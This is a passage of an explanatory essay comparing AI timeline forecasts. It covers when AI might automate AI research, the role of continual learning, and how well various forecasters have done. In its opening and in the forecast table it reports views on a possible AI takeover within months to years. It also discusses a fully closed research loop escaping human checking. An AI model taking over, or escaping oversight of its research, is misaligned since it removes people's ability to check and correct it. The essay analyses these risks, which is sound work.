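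According to Mowshowitz, Christiano thinks that at the current pace AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. *'Sock puppets'* (Forbes Australia, November 2026) quoted him as seeing a "high risk" of a takeover within three years. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Nextgov/FCW, November 2026) reported that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei gave a 90% chance in February 2026 that AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within ten years, and he expected it within a few.

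Sceptics' forecasts are about different events again. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* (November 2025) that AGI would not arrive during President Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Arvind Narayanan, who leads a Princeton team that evaluates AI agents, gives no date. He predicts that even if AI could do every well-defined task in most office jobs, there would be no sudden jump, because people would still do the work between the tasks, which is essential but hard to specify.

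| Forecaster | Date | Event | Forecast | Role of continual learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | June 2025 | AI learns any white-collar job as well as a person does | Even odds by 2032 | It is the event |
| Kokotajlo | June 2025 | Much the same | Even odds by the end of 2028 | Follows from automated coding |
| Marcus | November 2025 | AGI | Probably not this decade | Stresses unreliability instead |
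| Amodei | February 2026 | "Country of geniuses" | 90% within ten years | Probably unnecessary |
| Clark | Spring 2026 | AI builds its successor alone | Over 60% by the end of 2028 | Engineering skill may be enough |
| Greenblatt | August 2026 | AI research automated | Median 2031 | Less than human-level learning is enough |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 | Kokotajlo expects it to arrive as research speeds up |
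| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | As for SAR |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | Thinks Patel overrates it |
| Sentinel | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 | — |
| Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover | Possible within 6–12 months | Research can be automated as mathematics was |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 | Not needed to automate AI research |
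| Narayanan | Autumn 2026 | Sudden jump from automating tasks | Not expected | People keep the work nobody can specify |

In June 2025 Patel and Kokotajlo forecast much the same event, but their dates were four years apart because Kokotajlo expected automated coding to bring about continual learning sooner. In their exchange after Patel's essay that month, Kokotajlo called this their only serious disagreement.

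As recently as early 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. His forecast has since changed a lot because he changed his mind about whether AI research needs continual learning. No company solved continual learning in the meantime.

### What AI Futures changed in its model

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates both earlier and later. In its *AI Futures Model*, released in December 2025, the group forecast the full automation of coding three to five years later than in its previous model, largely because it now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. The new model's forecast for superintelligence was 2034, according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds', expert warns*.

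The forecast dates then began to move earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August it was November 2027, while Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), Lifland's 80% interval ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

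The group originally extrapolated METR's time horizons, but nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would have. In August it added two other methods, one based on revenue and one on coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes software engineers. The uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was twofold in August, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would provide a 20-fold uplift. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the forecast for an Automated Coder is May 2028.

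If the forecast instead starts from the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported in April, with everything else the same, uplift minus one has to grow from 3 to 19. That takes only 13 months and gives September 2027. The date therefore shifts by eight months depending on how far staff surveys are trusted. The method also assumes that the curve stays smooth. If the last part of a programmer's job depends on knowledge that people build up over years with one codebase, uplift could flatten well before it reaches 20.

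By November the model had proved wrong on an important point, how much AI was already speeding up research. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had almost doubled and attributed about 80% of the increase to AI. Lifland and colleagues convert this into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. The forecasts had lengthened in December 2025 because the model assumed that AI would not speed up research much before it automated coding, and this turned out to be the weak assumption.

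The group kept the model but threw out the simulated futures that did not match METR's estimate. In the remaining futures, the median date for SAR is February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026 makes the dates later. Simpler methods mostly give later dates too. Extrapolations give July or September 2027 from research taste, late 2027 from Anthropic's figures on automated tasks, and mid-2028 from the staff's self-reported productivity.

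Filtering keeps fewer than 40 of every 1,000 simulated futures, and these are the model's most unusual ones. If the model's error came from its structure rather than from overly cautious settings, the remaining futures are a poor guide to what comes next. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion.

The updates are also large because METR's central estimate is high, and outsiders can check little of the evidence behind it. At the low end of METR's range, progress is 1.3 times as fast, and AI's 80% share of the increase would make the AI-driven speed-up about 1.24. That is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to Mowshowitz.

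### How much continual learning matters to the result

A simple formula separates the disagreements. Let P be the chance that AI takes over AI research and the research loop then keeps accelerating, all by some date such as the end of 2030. Let a be the chance that AI can do everything else in research by then, leaving aside learning on the job. Let q be the chance that research can do without continual learning, and s the chance that, if research does need it, continual learning arrives in time. Then

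P = a × [q + (1 − q) · s] × P(r > 1)

where r is the returns to research. The first two factors together give the chance that AI automates research, which is roughly what a forecast of SAR is about. The last factor turns this into an explosion. The table uses a = 0.7 throughout. These numbers are invented, and their only purpose is to show how the parts interact.

| q | s | Chance that AI automates research | P if P(r > 1) = 0.5 | P if P(r > 1) = 0.2 |
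|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Raising q from 0.2 to 0.8 lifts P from 0.21 to about 0.32. Cutting the last factor from 0.5 to 0.2 then lowers P to about 0.13, below where it started. Someone could therefore be certain that AI research does not need continual learning and still think an explosion unlikely, because ideas may get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

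The second and third rows give almost the same P for opposite reasons. Somebody like Amodei, who thinks learning on the job probably does not matter, has a high q. Kokotajlo could accept Patel's low q and still reach the same forecast, because automated coding would make s high. Patel's 2025 view is closer to the last row, where q and s are both low and P is only a third as large. So although most of the debate has been about whether research needs continual learning, the answer makes much difference to the forecast only for people who also think continual learning will be slow to arrive.

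The factors are not really independent. If AI can master research with frozen weights, it is probably also better at the rest of research than a pessimist assumes, so a and q should rise together. A method that let models learn from few examples might also raise r, since researchers would get more from each experiment. If the initial speed-up is large enough, years of progress may be possible in months even if r is not above 1.

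The timing of a breakthrough in continual learning also matters. In June 2025 Patel argued that the computing power used in the largest training runs, which had grown more than fourfold a year, could not keep growing at that rate past 2030. After that, progress would depend mostly on better algorithms, so the chance of AGI in any given year would fall sharply. On that view, a breakthrough in 2029 would matter far more than the same one in 2035.

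TED-AI requires more than SAR, because a system that excels at AI research must still become good at everything else. AI Futures puts the two milestones close together, and Patel expects automated researchers to make as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6. But if office work can be learned only by doing it, TED-AI should arrive much later than SAR. Continual learning may therefore have less effect on when the research loop closes than on what the loop produces.

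### Which forecasters have done well

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored forecasts about AI against 18 months of progress. He found that the general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and most of what they expected in six months took six to 18 months.

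Some forecasts were far too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had already passed that level by July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that the best score on FrontierMath would reach 32% by the end of the year, but it was 94% by September. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) notes that in 2022 a group of superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that score in July 2025. By contrast, the scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about the years up to 2026 has held up surprisingly well.

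This record should move people towards the bullish forecasters, but by less than the number of hits suggests, because the misses are not independent. AI progress in 2026 was extremely fast on work that a program can score, and anyone who expected that would have been right about most of the other numbers too.

Bullish forecasts about AI's effects outside the tests have been less accurate. Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. This happened at Anthropic but not across the industry, and Mowshowitz counts the prediction as wrong. Narayanan recalls that a year ago many people expected software output to explode once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many teams have since roughly reached that point, but they ship software only moderately faster. Douglas's prediction of a satisfying solution to continual learning in 2026 has not come true on the usual reading.

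The sceptics' record is also mixed, but in a different way. Marcus pointed out in November 2025 that even Kokotajlo no longer expected AGI this decade, but a year later Kokotajlo expected it again. Nobody can score Marcus's own forecast until 2029. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, published in May 2026, Marcus noted that METR's headline time horizons are based on a 50% success rate on software tasks, which is a low standard for anyone who wants to hand over a job. OpenAI's data from October support this point, since agents finished fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks without help.

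AI Futures has forecast progress that was too fast in some respects and too slow in others. In August it found that progress was running at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, but in November it found that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario. It published its longer timelines in December 2025, about two months after Anthropic's benchmark scores had started to rise faster.

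Automating AI research means automating a job rather than passing a test, which favours the sceptics, but the employer is also the company that builds the AI and knows best how to use it. As a rough check, Todd's rule is that company leaders' goals take between one and three times as long as planned. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028, about 16 months away, so under this rule it would arrive between then and the end of 2030. This is only a guess, because the rule comes from much shorter forecasts, but the range covers Clark's date and most of Patel's and ends just before Greenblatt's.

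### Whether the explosion question matters

Noah Smith thinks people spend too much effort on this debate. He argues on Noahpinion that an intelligence explosion will happen if it is possible, and that slowing AI down would only postpone it. Halving the pace of progress might move it from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. Only a complete halt would prevent it, and he doesn't believe anyone could achieve one. Once an explosion began, he argues, AI safety research would fall behind immediately.

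Smith also doubts that an explosion would look very different from what is already happening, since at the current steady rate AI will be superhuman in most fields within fairly few years. The economic effects may come in jumps with or without an explosion. Studies of electrification and computerised machines found that a technology does little for an industry until it is good enough to be worth adopting, and then raises productivity quickly for a while.

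The argument about delay is weaker than the one about jumps. Two to five years is a long time in a field that moves this fast. Mowshowitz thinks people need that time, and he has seen no plan likely to make superintelligence go well if it arrives in 2027. A slowdown could also apply to the loop, for example by limiting how soon a new model may work on its successor. That would change both when AI reaches the threshold and how fast its abilities rise afterward.

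Narayanan doubts that an explosion is close but takes the possibility seriously. In a July keynote, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan said that it is right to treat AI as a normal technology unless something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. Narayanan considers a fully closed research process a better target for regulation than superintelligence or the amount of computing power, because people would lose the chance to check what the AI is doing there.

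Smith's point about jumps applies to continual learning. If this one missing ability keeps models out of many jobs, a model that acquired it would become worth using for all of them at about the same time. The economy could then change very suddenly even if r were well below 1.

### What to watch in 2027

Both sides expect benchmark scores to keep rising, so data on real work should help more than another record to decide between them. Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that influential forecasts have AI finishing, by next year, tasks that would take a person years. Naam finds that the length of the research tasks OpenAI's agents can handle at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart would predict.

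OpenAI's figures allow a rough projection. The share of four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents finished without help rose from 13% to 35% in the seven months to October, a 3.6-fold increase in the odds (from 0.15 to 0.54). If the odds keep multiplying at that rate, the share will be about 66% in May 2027 and 87% in December 2027. AI Futures should expect at least that, with tasks of several days following closely behind. Sceptics should expect growth to slow because the remaining tasks are the messy ones. Researchers may also hand over harder tasks as the models improve, which would hold the share down, so OpenAI would need to report how much of its work goes to agents too.

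Another test is whether the pace of progress rises along with automation. In August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work. Narayanan predicts that this share can climb towards 100% without any sudden change. If the share doubled while Anthropic's models kept improving at about twice their old pace, that would support Narayanan and also Naam, who thinks the feedback loop is far too weak to sustain itself. A rise to three or four times the old pace would support AI Futures. Outsiders can check this only if companies keep giving groups like METR access and let them publish more.

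AI's research taste should also show by the autumn which side is right. By AI Futures' extrapolation, AI will have good enough research taste for SAR between July and September. If that is correct, an agent that repeated the shadow evaluations should produce a paper that the graders would accept, and OpenAI's researchers should begin to credit AI with the core ideas behind a new model.

The order of events would be evidence about q. If a company handed nearly all of its research to models with frozen weights, that would show Patel's original view, from 2025, was wrong. If automation stalled while agents kept repeating mistakes that a person would have learned from, and then resumed after a company released a model that keeps learning, that view would have been right.

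A year without major advances would be a serious failure for AI Futures' forecast but would count less against the others. Mowshowitz would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to SAR even by the end of 2028, and the dates Clark and Patel forecast would not yet have arrived.
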